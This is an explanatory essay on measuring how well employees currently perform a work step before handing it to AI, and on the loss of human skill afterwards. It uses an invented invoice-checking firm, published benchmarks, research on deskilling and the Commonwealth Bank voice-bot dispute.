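# Testing AI against current human performance before automating a work step, and the loss of human skill afterwards

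## The two problems and the terms used

Organisations increasingly give artificial intelligence (AI) single tasks that employees used to do, such as reading a scan or checking a bill. Before doing this, an organisation needs to know how well its people do the task now, because the AI has to match that performance. It also needs to consider what will happen to their skill once they stop doing the task, since someone will still have to notice if the AI goes wrong.

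In this invented example, a firm receives 10,000 invoices a month from its suppliers. Of these, 200 are faulty, for example because the price is wrong or the firm has already paid the same bill. Clerks check every invoice before payment. They catch 170 of the faulty ones and miss 30. Their *catch rate*, the share of real faults that a person or system detects, is 170 out of 200, or 85%.

Plain accuracy would be a much less useful measure than the catch rate. If the clerks never query a sound invoice, they are right about 9,970 invoices in 10,000, or 99.7%, but a clerk who approved every invoice without checking would still be right 98% of the time. The firm has to count false alarms as well as the catch rate, because a clerk who rejected every invoice would catch all 200 faults.

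### Choosing the wrong yardstick

Suppose a vendor offers this firm an AI that checks invoices, and the finance director requires it to catch every faulty one. An AI that misses between 1 and 29 a month will fail that test, even though it would do better than the clerks, who will go on missing 30.

The director could just as easily make the opposite mistake. Suppose the director has never measured the clerks' performance and believes, because of one bad month some years ago, that they miss 50 faulty invoices. Any AI that misses between 31 and 49 would then look like an improvement, and the firm would buy it and pay more faulty invoices than before.

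In a 1969 essay on public policy, the economist Harold Demsetz named the habit behind the first mistake the "nirvana approach". Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021) reproduces the passage. Demsetz thought too many economists compared an existing institution with an ideal, found a gap, and concluded that the institution was inefficient. He preferred to compare the real arrangements available, all of them flawed. The invoice firm could make this mistake about its clerks as well as about the AI. The clerks' 30 misses also look bad compared with zero, and a director who focused on them might replace the clerks with something worse.

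Demsetz still allowed the ideal to be used for measuring how far each real option falls short, so that the one that falls short least can be chosen. A test of invoice checking needs a similar basis for comparison. The *reference standard* is the best available determination of the right answer for each case, and the firm scores both the clerks and the AI against it. The clerks' own records cannot supply it, because they show only the 170 faults the clerks caught. Someone has to find the other 30, which are among the approved invoices, by other means before the firm can calculate that the clerks caught 85%.

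That 85% is the firm's *human baseline*, the measured performance of the people who do the step now, on the same kind of work and under real conditions. A *workflow step* is one part of a longer process, with a defined input and output and someone who uses the output. Here the input is an invoice, the output is a decision to approve or query it, and the user is whoever makes the payment.

AI researchers often mean something broader by a human baseline. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework for comparing AI with human abilities in general, proposes giving the same tasks, instructions and access to tools to the AI and to a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Equal conditions also matter to a firm automating one step, but the relevant humans are the people who do that step now. Most educated adults have never checked a supplier's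 invoice, so an AI could beat them comfortably and still be worse than the invoice firm's clerks. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) makes the general point that a claim of "human-level" performance depends on the benchmark and on which humans the researchers sampled.

### What happens once the clerks stop

Suppose the firm avoids both mistakes. It measures its clerks' performance, finds an AI that does at least as well, and hands over the step. The clerks move to other duties, but one of them remains responsible for noticing if the AI fails. Noticing failures requires skill at checking invoices, which nobody in the firm now practises. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had already described this problem in 1983.

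Buying a better AI does not prevent the loss of skill. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) presents an economic model of a firm whose workers take over when an AI fails. In the model, when the AI becomes more reliable, the firm needs its workers' skill less often, but they also use it less often and are rustier when they are needed. This conclusion comes from reasoning, not measurement, and it rests on assumptions. One is that workers who are already at least as good as the AI keep their skill at its current level. A firm that takes every clerk off the work has no obvious reason to count on that.

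The loss of human skill matters most during a *failure episode*, a period when the AI's error rate is far higher than it was in testing. For example, a large supplier might change the layout of its invoices, causing the AI to read the wrong column as the price. The firm would then need someone who can spot a bad invoice, even if it may get by without one in an ordinary month.

Lost practice also makes it harder to compare the AI with people later. The baseline of 85% describes people who check invoices all day, and the firm can measure it only while people still do that work. Two years after the handover, the director may want to know whether the AI still outperforms people. The firm could put some former clerks back on the work for a month, but they would be out of practice, and their poor scores would make the AI look better by comparison. The firm also can't learn much by counting the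 faults that the AI reports. If the count drops, suppliers may have become more careful, or the AI may have begun to miss faults, and the director can't tell which without an independent check.

### Three meanings of deskilling

People use "deskilling" to mean at least three different things. The oldest is a claim about how employers design jobs. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), Harry Braverman argued that management under capitalism breaks skilled work into simple parts to make labour cheaper and to control it.

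One of Braverman's examples is a bookkeeper. In the office of a lawyer with a few clients, the bookkeeper makes out each bill and enters it in the accounts at once. With hundreds of bills a month, the same bookkeeper saves them up and spends a day or two entering them all together, but still understands the whole job. The decisive change comes when an employer gives each operation to a different person. Braverman took the employer's motive from Charles Babbage, who explained it in 1832. A worker who does the whole job must be skilled enough for its hardest part, and the employer pays for that skill even during the easy parts. If the employer splits the job, he pays only for the skill each part requires. Babbage's figures for pin-making implied that a workshop staffed entirely by full craftsmen would have paid more than twice as much for labour, even if they worked as fast as workers who each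 did one part.

Braverman thought that Frederick Taylor, the American engineer behind "scientific management", had turned this into a system. Taylor spent twenty-six years on metal-cutting experiments and reduced the results to a slide rule. Machinists who had used their own judgement then had to follow instructions that management derived from it. Braverman called this the separation of conception from execution, in which some people plan the work and others carry it out. He found the same separation in offices. Accounts payable, the department that handles suppliers' invoices, was among the first to use computers. The computer could have put the divided job back together, but employers instead built a new hierarchy around it. The operators at the bottom punched data onto cards, a job that took a week or two to learn.

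*Braverman and Labor and Monopoly Capital*, a retrospective article, reports that scholars widely regard Braverman's book as the founding text of labour process theory, the study of how employers organise and control work. Critics object that new technology also creates demand for new skills, and *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (2026) partly agrees, calling the link between technology and deskilling neither linear nor deterministic. Some of this criticism may oversimplify Braverman's argument. According to Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman's Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025), he thought it too simple to say that capitalism steadily pushes workers into more menial jobs. Belshaw (2026), in *On deskilling, mis-skilling, and never-skilling*, reads him as asking who gets to decide that a skill should go. This reading captures his concern with control but leaves out wages, which he put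 close to the centre of his argument.

A firm with 10,000 invoices does not have to settle this dispute, but it needs to understand that Braverman's claim concerns jobs, and that a job can lose its skill while no individual loses any. If the firm replaces an experienced bookkeeper with three cheaper recruits, the bookkeeper leaves as capable as before. A firm that can describe invoice checking as a step with a defined input and output has already done much of the dividing of work that Braverman described, which is partly why an AI can take the step over.

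The second meaning of *deskilling* is a person's loss of a skill through lack of practice. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026), a paper on medical training, defines it as "a regression through disuse". It shows up as a drop in *unaided performance*, which is how well a person does the step with the AI switched off. If a clerk caught 85% of faults before the handover and catches fewer without the AI a year later, on comparable invoices, the likely explanation is deskilling. It is best to use *deskilling* on its own for this meaning and to attach Braverman's name to the other.

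*Never-skilling* is the failure of newcomers to acquire a skill because the work that would have taught it has been automated. Berzin and Topol, in *Preserving clinical skills in the age of AI assistance* (2025), list it as a danger for doctors, along with deskilling and "mis-skilling", in which people pick up the AI's errors and biases. Natali and colleagues, in *AI-induced deskilling in medicine*, use the phrase "upskilling inhibition" for much the same loss of chances to learn. Never-skilling is harder to detect than deskilling because a clerk who joined after the step was automated has no earlier score to compare against. The firm would have to compare that clerk's skill with that of past recruits after the same time in the job.

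Experienced workers may be at risk of this as well as beginners. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* notes that expertise is uneven, and that a doctor with long general experience may never have learned to recognise a particular condition. Similarly, if a new kind of invoice fraud appears after the handover, a clerk with twenty years' experience has had no more practice at spotting it than a recruit.

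### Automation, assistance and review

"Using AI to check invoices" could describe three different arrangements. Under full automation, the AI approves or queries each invoice and no clerk looks at it. Under assistance, the clerk still checks every invoice and makes the decision, with the AI's suggestions on the screen. Under review, the AI makes the decision and a person, the *reviewer*, checks its output instead of doing the step. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling*, an article about doctors, places clinical tasks along a spectrum from human practice to full automation, and in practice the three arrangements do overlap. For example, if a reviewer approves everything within a second, the step is effectively automated, even if the firm's procedures call it review.

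Each arrangement calls for a different test. The firm needs to know the AI's own catch rate for automation, and the combined catch rate of the clerk and the AI for assistance. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) argue in *Position* for more of these joint tests, which they call centaur evaluations. A good joint result does not justify removing the clerk, who may have been correcting the AI. Review depends heavily on which invoices reach the reviewer. If the firm sends only those the AI has queried, the reviewer can correct false alarms but will never see a faulty invoice that the AI approved.

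The arrangements also leave people with different amounts of practice. An assisted clerk still examines invoices, though perhaps less attentively. A reviewer practises judging the AI's answers, which may or may not preserve the ability to find a fault from scratch. *Ontological deskilling*, in its survey of earlier work on doctors, describes a worry about this move from carrying out a task to supervising it. After full automation, the clerk stops practising. Because AI in medicine still mostly assists, evidence that doctors lose or keep their skill may not apply to clerks who no longer do the work.

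Reviewers and assisted clerks are also both at risk of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The European Union's AI Act, in the version on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a form that lets human overseers remain aware of this tendency, override the system's output and stop the system. These requirements are sensible, but they concern what an overseer knows and is able to do, and an overseer who is fully aware of automation bias could still miss most of the faults.

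### Terms for testing and monitoring

Before the handover, the firm can test the AI in a *shadow run*, in which the AI processes live invoices and the firm records its output without using it. The clerks carry on as usual, so the AI's mistakes do no harm, and the firm can compare both sets of decisions on the same invoices. It can judge the results with a *non-inferiority test*, a statistical test of whether a new method is worse than the old one by no more than a set margin. The firm has to choose the margin before it sees any results, because a director who likes the AI could otherwise pick one that lets it pass.

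Once the AI is doing the work, the firm can plant a *seeded error*, a known fault such as a wrong price on an invoice, to see whether anyone catches it. Because the firm already knows the right answer, it does not have to search for what the AI or the reviewer missed. It can also keep a *hand-checked sample*, a random share of invoices that clerks still process without seeing the AI's output. This keeps those clerks in practice to some degree and gives the firm a current measure of human performance to compare with the AI's.

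## Measuring how well people do the step now

In the invented example, the firm already knows that its clerks catch 85% of the faulty invoices. A real firm would have to work this out, and most of the effort would go into deciding which work to measure, choosing the invoices and establishing which of them really were faulty.

### What the step includes

Before a firm scores anybody, it has to settle where the step begins and ends and what counts as an output. A clerk might see that a supplier has charged $510 for something priced at $500, correct the figure and approve the invoice. The firm will record an approval, and if it counts only queries as catches, it will score the clerk as having missed a fault that she found and fixed. The firm also has to decide whether phoning the supplier about a query is part of the step. If the AI will only raise queries, someone will still have to make the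 calls, and the firm shouldn't count that time as a saving.

Written procedures are a poor guide to what clerks do. In *Office Procedure as Practical Action*, Suchman (1983) studied an accounts payable office whose written procedure had seven steps, from issuing a purchase order to filing the paid invoice. Under this procedure, the clerk matched each invoice with the order and the record of goods received, then checked details such as price, quantity and sales tax.

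Suchman recorded how a clerk handled a supplier's bill marked overdue. The purchase order was missing. The supplier had delivered eight items, but the office could find payments for only two, and the supplier was billing for only two more. The clerk noticed that one paid invoice in the file was a second page without a first, and that the tax on it was too high for the single item it listed. The missing page must have covered the other four items. She and her supervisor decided to pay the overdue bill and ask the supplier for the missing page.

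None of this detective work appears in the seven steps. Suchman followed one episode in one office, so the study can't show how often clerks do this work. But a firm that measured only matching and checking would have overlooked arguably the most skilled part of the job. Suchman thought fully automating this work was neither possible nor desirable. AI systems can now search files and write to suppliers, so this may no longer be true, but a firm can test an AI on the detective work only if it knows that clerks do it.

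Someone should sit with the clerks for a few days and list whatever they do that the procedure leaves out. Asking them is less reliable, because people describe their work as more orderly than it is. For example, a clerk who sees the same wrong price three times may tell the purchasing department that its price list is out of date, which prevents future faults but doesn't raise her catch rate. Other contributions are even easier to overlook. *Vignette 1*, a summary of fieldwork by Anderson, Hughes and Sharrock in a catering firm, describes how staff stamped, initialled and coded invoices as the invoices went round the office, which let colleagues see how far each one had got. A firm planning to automate the step can then assign each item on the list to the AI or a person, or knowingly do without it.

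### Choosing the cases

The firm should use real invoices that its clerks have already handled, and someone outside the team should pick them at random. But a purely random sample may contain too few faulty invoices. In the invented firm, 1,000 random invoices would contain about 20 faulty ones, so one extra miss would lower the catch rate by five percentage points. A rare and expensive fault, such as a bill from a supplier that doesn't exist, might not turn up at all.

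The usual remedy is to take extra cases from the groups where faults are common or costly, and then correct for the oversampling. Suppose 500 of the month's 10,000 invoices are for large sums. The firm could examine all 500, plus one in ten of the remaining 9,500. Large invoices would then make up about a third of the sample but only 5% of the work. If clerks take more care over large sums, the fault rate in the raw sample would be too low, so the firm has to count each ordinary invoice in the sample ten times when it calculates the overall rate.

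The sample also needs to cover a long enough period. In a vaccine trial in the Philippines, two people separately typed in each form. *The data management of a phase III efficacy trial* reports that error rates took six to seven months to settle. The rates also varied considerably between types of form and were high on the forms for serious adverse events. If an invoice firm measured new recruits in a quiet month, it would learn little about how well experienced clerks perform at the end of the financial year.

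### Finding the right answers

To set the reference standard, two experienced people should check each sampled invoice against the order and the delivery record, without seeing the clerk's decision or each other's. A third person should settle their disagreements. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) address this kind of scoring in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for what AI developers should publish about tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. Where people grade the answers, developers should state how many graded each one, whether they knew whose answer they were grading, how they resolved disagreements and how often they agreed. McCaslin and colleagues also warn that a majority vote can suppress a legitimate dissent, and that a single adjudicator can have too much influence. The invoice firm should therefore require its adjudicator to look at fresh evidence,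 such as the supplier's contract, and record a reason for each decision.

Raw agreement is misleading when faults are rare. Two scorers who each flagged 2% of invoices at random would agree about 96% of the time, because they would both pass nearly everything. Cohen's kappa, one of the statistics McCaslin and colleagues suggest, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

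The two random scorers would get a kappa of about zero. Two scorers who each flagged 2% and agreed on 99% of invoices would get about 0.74.

Even careful scorers overlook things. Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, cite error rates of 16.4% to 30% for human inspection in other fields. Using two people helps only where they disagree. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* describes a study in which staff entered data twice and a supervisor resolved the discrepancies, and it reports a final error rate of 0%. But if both typists misread a digit the same way, the supervisor would have seen no discrepancy and the error would remain. An invoice firm can look for such shared errors in records its scorers did not produce, such as suppliers' account statements and later refunds of duplicate payments.

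Some invoices will remain doubtful even after adjudication. In a sample text that McCaslin and colleagues offer as a model, the graders exclude answers on which they can't reach consensus. That may be reasonable in an examination, but clerks have to approve or query every invoice. If the firm drops the hardest cases, it will overstate how well its clerks do, and perhaps how well the AI does too. It would do better to keep them as a separate group and report the results with and without them.

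### Severity, time and cost

Error rates depend heavily on what counts as an error. *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction* cites a study in which single workers extracting data from journal articles had an error rate of about 30%, but that study counted any small discrepancy as an error. Garza and colleagues note that differences in counting alone can change a rate by a factor of two or more. The rate also depends on whether errors are measured per data field or per participant. At one site in the West African study, the staff's first attempt had errors in 2.12% of data fields, but these errors affected the records of 44% of the participants.

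The firm should choose its unit of measurement in advance and grade each fault by its consequences. It might record how much money was at risk, whether the firm could have recovered it, and whether the clerk caught the fault. A clerk who misses ten small rounding errors does less harm than one who pays a large bill twice. The firm should grade false alarms the same way, because querying a correct invoice delays payment and takes up the supplier's time.

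The baseline should include time because people can usually improve their accuracy by taking longer. A catch rate of 85% at two minutes an invoice is not equivalent to 85% at ten minutes. The firm should record the clerk's working time, including time spent on queries, and the delay before payment. It can then work out the cost of processing each invoice, including wages, supervision and any late-payment charges.

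### Which people to compare the AI with

If the AI would take over all the current clerks' work, the natural comparison is their average, 85% in the example, because that is the performance the firm would give up. But an average can hide differences between clerks that matter when choosing which work to give the AI. Suppose half of the month's invoices go to clerks who catch 95 of the 100 faults in them, and the other half go to clerks who catch 75 of 100. Together they still catch 170 of 200 faults, or 85%. A vendor now offers an AI that catches 88%.

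| Arrangement (invented figures) | Faults caught out of 200 |
|---|---|
| All clerks continue as now | 170 |
| AI takes over all the work | 176 |
| AI takes over only the weaker clerks' half | 183 |
| Weaker clerks reach the stronger clerks' standard | 190 |

A director who knew only the average would see that the AI's 88% is better than the workers' 85% and might give all the work to the AI. The spread between workers matters as much as the average because it reveals these other options, including one that needs no AI. Training may not close the gap between workers, but the firm can't consider it until it knows the gap exists.

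Real differences can be far larger. The four sites in the West African study used the same system, yet the share of fields with errors ranged from 0.02% to 2.12%, about a hundredfold difference, so an average would describe none of the sites well. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), a critique of claims that AI outperforms people on language tests, recommends publishing each person's answers so that readers can find the best and worst scores. It also recommends stating how researchers combined the answers, since an average and a majority vote can give different human scores.

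A firm has to read individual scores cautiously. A clerk who caught 18 of 20 faults may be no better than one who caught 16. Managers often give awkward invoices to their best people, who may then have the worst scores. The firm also can't rely on seniority to identify its best clerks. The study with the 30% error rate found similar rates whatever the workers' experience, while pilot data in *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant* showed more errors among less experienced people.

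The best worker's results show what a person can achieve on this work, but they make a poor pass mark for the AI. The best clerk can't check all 10,000 invoices, and requiring the AI to match that clerk could mean rejecting an improvement on what the firm has now.

Two people checking each other set a higher standard. If two clerks each caught 85% of faults and their misses were unrelated, only 2.25% of faults would escape both, and the firm would catch about 195 of the 200. In practice, two clerks are likely to miss some of the same faults. Garza and colleagues found a pooled error rate of 0.29% when one person entered data and 0.14% when two did, a much smaller reduction than unrelated errors would produce. Those figures come from different studies, so the comparison is rough. If two people already check the invoice firm's large invoices, the AI has to match the pair on those. Where only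 one person checks, adding a second is an alternative to the AI, but it would roughly double the checking labour and produce more false alarms.

If a firm would keep its clerks and their current AI tool unless it adopted a new system, it should compare the new system with clerks using that tool. The new system could outperform unaided clerks and still do worse than clerks with the tool. The firm also needs to know how well the clerks perform unaided, because it will rely on their unaided work if the tool fails.

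All these comparisons are with people who do the job. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* instead proposes a broad sample of adults, in order to place an AI system within the range of human ability in areas such as memory and reasoning. The paper describes testing on real deployment workflows as critical and says that its own tests are no substitute for it.

### What makes a baseline current

Most firms already have some figure for how well people do the step, but it may come from an audit several years ago, a service agreement or a manager's memory. Suppliers and staff will have changed since the audit, and a 95% target in a service agreement shows only what someone hoped for. A manager's memory can be just as unreliable, as the finance director's was in the invented example.

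Published error rates can also mislead. *Text data extraction for a prospective, research-focused data mart* compared automatic extraction of lung-test results with manual entry. The manual work contained six errors in 1,100 values, about 0.5%, against a published rate of 10% for a similar method. Double entry and the extractor's knowledge of the material help explain the low rate. A hospital that relied on the published rate might have thought that software with a 5% error rate would make half as many mistakes as its staff, when it would have made about nine times as many. Garza and colleagues found rates ranging from 2 to 2,784 errors per 10,000 fields across studies published between 1978 and 2008, so someone could find a published rate to support almost any conclusion about how software compares with people.

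A recent measurement can also mislead if the clerks have begun using AI. Testing them with the tool measures the combined performance of the clerks and the tool. If the firm takes the tool away for the test, the clerks may do worse than they did before they started using it, as possibly happened with doctors who had got used to AI help with colonoscopies. Some clerks may not want to work without the tool, and those who agree to may differ from the rest.

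The firm should therefore ask clerks what tools they use, including any chatbots it didn't provide, and when they started. If it still has the invoices and supporting documents from before that date, it can score the clerks' work on them. Those invoices may have been easier or harder than current ones, but the clerks checked them unaided. If the documents are gone, the firm can measure unaided performance now, but the result may be too low.

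### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

Figures for how much work people do also have to be current, as a dispute at Commonwealth Bank of Australia showed in 2025. That July, the bank told the finance workers' union that it would cut 90 jobs. According to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*, it planned to replace 45 of them with an AI voice bot. The bot had gone live in June, and iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles* describes it as screening incoming calls to work out what callers want and passing them to a specialist where appropriate.

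The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. Union members said that calls were increasing and that managers were offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, and in August the bank reversed its decision.

The bank told Information Age, an Australian technology news site, that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". It accepted that the jobs were not redundant and that it should have been more thorough, but it gave no call figures and did not say that the bot worked badly. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* reports a more specific admission, that management had not properly considered that a rise in calls would continue for several months. The Nightly's *Commonwealth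 Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*, citing the Australian Financial Review, also reports that the bank conceded calls had risen.

The bank's claim and the union's could both have been true. If the bot took 2,000 calls a week away from staff while customers made 3,000 more, staff would have answered 1,000 more calls a week than before, even though the bot had the effect the bank claimed. To decide how many people it needed, the bank had to know the total number of calls and whether it was rising, as well as the bot's effect. The argument was about the quantity of work, and these accounts contain no figures on how well staff or the bot dealt with callers. The case is therefore weak evidence that the bot was worse than people, but better evidence that a large company can announce job cuts based on an assessment it later has to disown.

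### Writing the baseline down

The firm needs to record how it measured its clerks as well as their score, so that a future manager can judge whether a new result is comparable with the old one. STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, has a short set of items for such a record. Each item has a minimum requirement and further details that earn full credit.

| Subject | Minimum | Further details for full credit | What the invoice firm might record |
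|---|---|---|---|
| People | Number and qualifications | How the testers recruited them, and any likely bias | Which clerks took part, their experience and who chose them |
| Results | Suitable summary statistics | Uncertainty, reasons for choosing those statistics, and differences from the AI's test | Catch rate and false alarms with their ranges, and whether the AI will see the same documents |
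| Conditions | Time allowed and resources available | How the testers motivated people, time actually spent, and any problems | Minutes per invoice, software in use, workload and interruptions |

If developers have no human baseline, they should explain why and offer another point of comparison.

A busy firm is likely to pay too little attention to the uncertainty item. If the invented firm treats its 200 faulty invoices as a sample of the clerks' usual work, catching 170 of them is consistent with a long-run catch rate of anywhere from about 80% to 90%. An AI that scored 87% in its own test would therefore not clearly be better than the clerks.

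AI researchers often don't report the conditions under which they tested people. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 benchmarks for AI models that interpret images. Researchers reported a human baseline for 49 of them, but they stated a time limit for only one of those 49. For the other 48, readers can't tell how long people had to answer.

STREAM covers reporting, so a firm could complete every item and still have measured its clerks badly. It also needs adapting for a workplace. McCaslin and colleagues want human experts to have strong incentives, such as bonuses for high scores, because a dangerous AI would look more capable if the experts it was compared with made little effort. But an invoice firm wants to know how its clerks do on an ordinary working day, and if it pays them a bonus for every fault they find during the test, it will set a standard they don't normally meet.

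### Cost, surveillance and changed behaviour

Measuring people this carefully can be expensive. *More than Marketing?* (2024), based on interviews with AI practitioners, found that they preferred tests designed for a particular use, but many said the expense of human annotation discouraged them from evaluating thoroughly by hand. If two people each re-check 1,000 invoices, they add 2,000 checks, equal to a fifth of the clerks' normal monthly work, not counting the time to settle disagreements. But the firm can use the same scored invoices to test the AI, and it would have needed the right answers for that test anyway. Where errors do little harm and are easy to reverse, a small sample may be enough, as long as the firm reports the wide margin of error.

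The worry about surveillance is harder to answer. After the voice-bot dispute, Commonwealth Bank (2026) announced a $90 million, three-year programme. It includes a portal that maps every role and shows staff which other jobs they could move into. In *Commonwealth Bank has mapped every task*, Neely (2026) reports that the bank's chief executive called staff nervousness perfectly understandable. Neely adds that the nervousness is rational when an employer can see which of your tasks AI might take. A map of tasks doesn't show how well anyone performs them. An invoice firm that scores individual clerks goes further, and the clerks have good reason to ask what it will do with the results.

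The firm can have someone outside the management line replace names with codes, but in a small team a manager may still guess who is who. A written agreement not to use the scores in decisions about pay, discipline or dismissals offers more protection, provided the firm keeps to it. A fair measurement may also help the clerks. In the invented firm, the director would learn from it that they miss 30 faulty invoices a month rather than 50.

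People may also work differently when they know someone is measuring them, perhaps especially if their jobs depend on the result. The firm can avoid most of this problem by scoring invoices that the clerks have already finished. It can tell the clerks before the scoring starts, because they can no longer change their decisions on those invoices.

Past invoices won't show how long each check took, or the unwritten work that Suchman found, so the firm will still need some observation. It can use the old invoices to check how much being observed affects the clerks. If they catch 92% of faults while being watched but caught 85% on comparable invoices beforehand, the firm should use 85% as its baseline. It should also doubt the times it recorded, since the clerks were probably taking more care than usual.

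## Testing the AI on the same work

The invoice firm now knows that its clerks catch 85% of faulty invoices. It also knows how long they take and how many false alarms they raise. Testing an AI against the clerks could take months, so the director may reasonably wonder whether someone else has already done it. AI companies and researchers publish many comparisons between AI and people, some on professional tasks.

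### Whether published comparisons are enough

The director should start from the fact that today's AI is strong. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of a new model, that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark and can fill in online forms and update customer records by operating a computer. A leading model can read an invoice, compare it with the order and write to the supplier about a discrepancy. The director needs to find out how often it does this correctly with the firm's own invoices.

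GDPval, which OpenAI published in September 2025, comes closest to a ready-made comparison of AI with human professionals. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), it has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, each ending in a finished piece of work. Professionals with an average of fourteen years' experience wrote the tasks and graded the results without knowing whether a person or an AI had produced them. The best model at the time did at least as well as the human expert on just under half the tasks. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025. It gave no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 EconoTimes report on the model's scores.

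The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published the Remote Labor Index a month after GDPval. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best AI agent passed on 2.5% of the projects. That figure is more than a year old and is no guide to what AI can do now, but it is still useful to compare it with GDPval, where AI was level with people about half the time. Much of the gap must come from the choice of tasks, since the freelance projects were longer and often involved several kinds of files.

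Choice of tasks matters just as much with newer models. Kan, Megalaa and Patel reported in *GDPx* (November 2026) that the best model scored 12% on their benchmark, which covers difficult work in fields such as chip design and quantitative trading. A director could correctly quote a published figure near 0% or near 100%, depending on the tasks tested.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks an AI can complete, based on estimates of how long each task takes skilled people. An AI's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated these measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The best models can now finish checkable tasks that take people several working days (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*), and the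 horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. METR also tested models on tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a thousand one-hour problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. By the same reasoning, a month of invoices is a task of a few minutes done 10,000 times. A time horizon of several days is far longer than the few minutes a clerk needs to check an invoice, but the firm's losses depend on the small share of checks that go wrong, so a 50% success rate would be no use to it. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because it would need many more tasks to measure one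 accurately.

METR's time horizons also depend on how accurately it measured human completion times. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the spread between individuals, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but change the doubling time by less than 10%. The trend is therefore more trustworthy than any single horizon. Faisal notes that the human times in the new set of tasks are mostly estimates.

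The best argument for a local test is that an AI's success rate can vary widely between tasks, even within one company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, describes how the company's own researchers use coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded without human help an estimated 79% of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, and 25% of the time when they wrote code for running finished models. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they handed over, so part of the rise may come from easier tasks. When success can differ this much between two kinds of work, a benchmark average is unlikely to predict the AI's catch rate on invoices.

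*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a local test of this sort at Epoch AI, a research organisation. Hong gave six models real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, even though two of them were at the top of Epoch's index of AI capability. Checking invoices is more routine than research, so the firm may well get a better result, but it can't predict that result from an index.

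Published scores can still save the firm some effort. Practitioners in *More than Marketing?* used low scores to rule models out more readily than they used high scores to approve them, which seems sensible. The rapid improvement in scores also matters to the firm, since an AI that fails the firm's test this spring may have a successor that passes in the autumn. But published scores can't give the firm a catch rate, a false-alarm rate, a list of the faults an AI tends to miss, or a cost. Margondai and colleagues point out that the popular claims of enormous savings on GDPval tasks count only the cost of running the model, and leave out the work of specifying the task, checking the output and fitting it into a process.

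### Replaying past invoices

The safest test uses invoices the firm has already processed. The AI gets the same documents the clerks had, and the firm scores the AI's decisions against the reference standard from the baseline. These decisions have no effect, and the firm can run thousands of invoices in a day.

The main danger is that the file already contains the answer. Suppose a clerk queried an invoice in March and the supplier sent a credit note in April. If the AI receives the file as it stands in December, it will see the credit note and query the invoice, and the firm will count this as a success even though it required no skill. Someone has to restore each file to its state when the clerk opened it by removing later emails, status codes and price corrections. Even the payment date can reveal the answer, because the firm pays disputed invoices late.

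Testers can check for leaks by giving the AI too little information to do the job. If it can still pick out faulty invoices from only their file names and dates, those details are revealing the answer. Researchers ran a similar test on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs. Models given only a bug's description located the faulty file far more often in the benchmark's projects than in other projects, which Margondai and colleagues take as a sign of memorisation.

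The vendor can leak answers too, for instance by training its product on past invoices that later turn up in the test. Public benchmarks have a similar problem, and Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks AI models, has given more weight to private test sets to prevent gaming. The firm's invoices are already private, but its staff can still make the test unreliable. If they keep adjusting the AI's instructions and rerunning the test until the score goes up, the instructions will suit those particular invoices. METR avoids this by adjusting a model's set-up on a small group of tasks and then measuring it on a larger, separate group. The firm could adjust the instructions using a few hundred invoices and withhold the rest for one final run.

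The conditions also have to be fair to the clerks. Margondai and colleagues describe a study in which an AI system diagnosed at least 80% of 304 published medical cases, while 21 doctors averaged 20%. The cases were unusually hard, and the doctors were generalists who could not use a search engine or consult a colleague. The invoice firm can instead handicap the AI by withholding a supplier contract that every clerk can look up.

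Sometimes the AI will be right and the reference standard wrong. Even MMLU, one of the most widely used AI benchmarks, has errors in 6.5% of its questions. The adjudicators should therefore recheck invoices where the AI's answer differs from the reference standard. They should also recheck those where the clerks' answers differ from it, or the corrections will all favour the AI.

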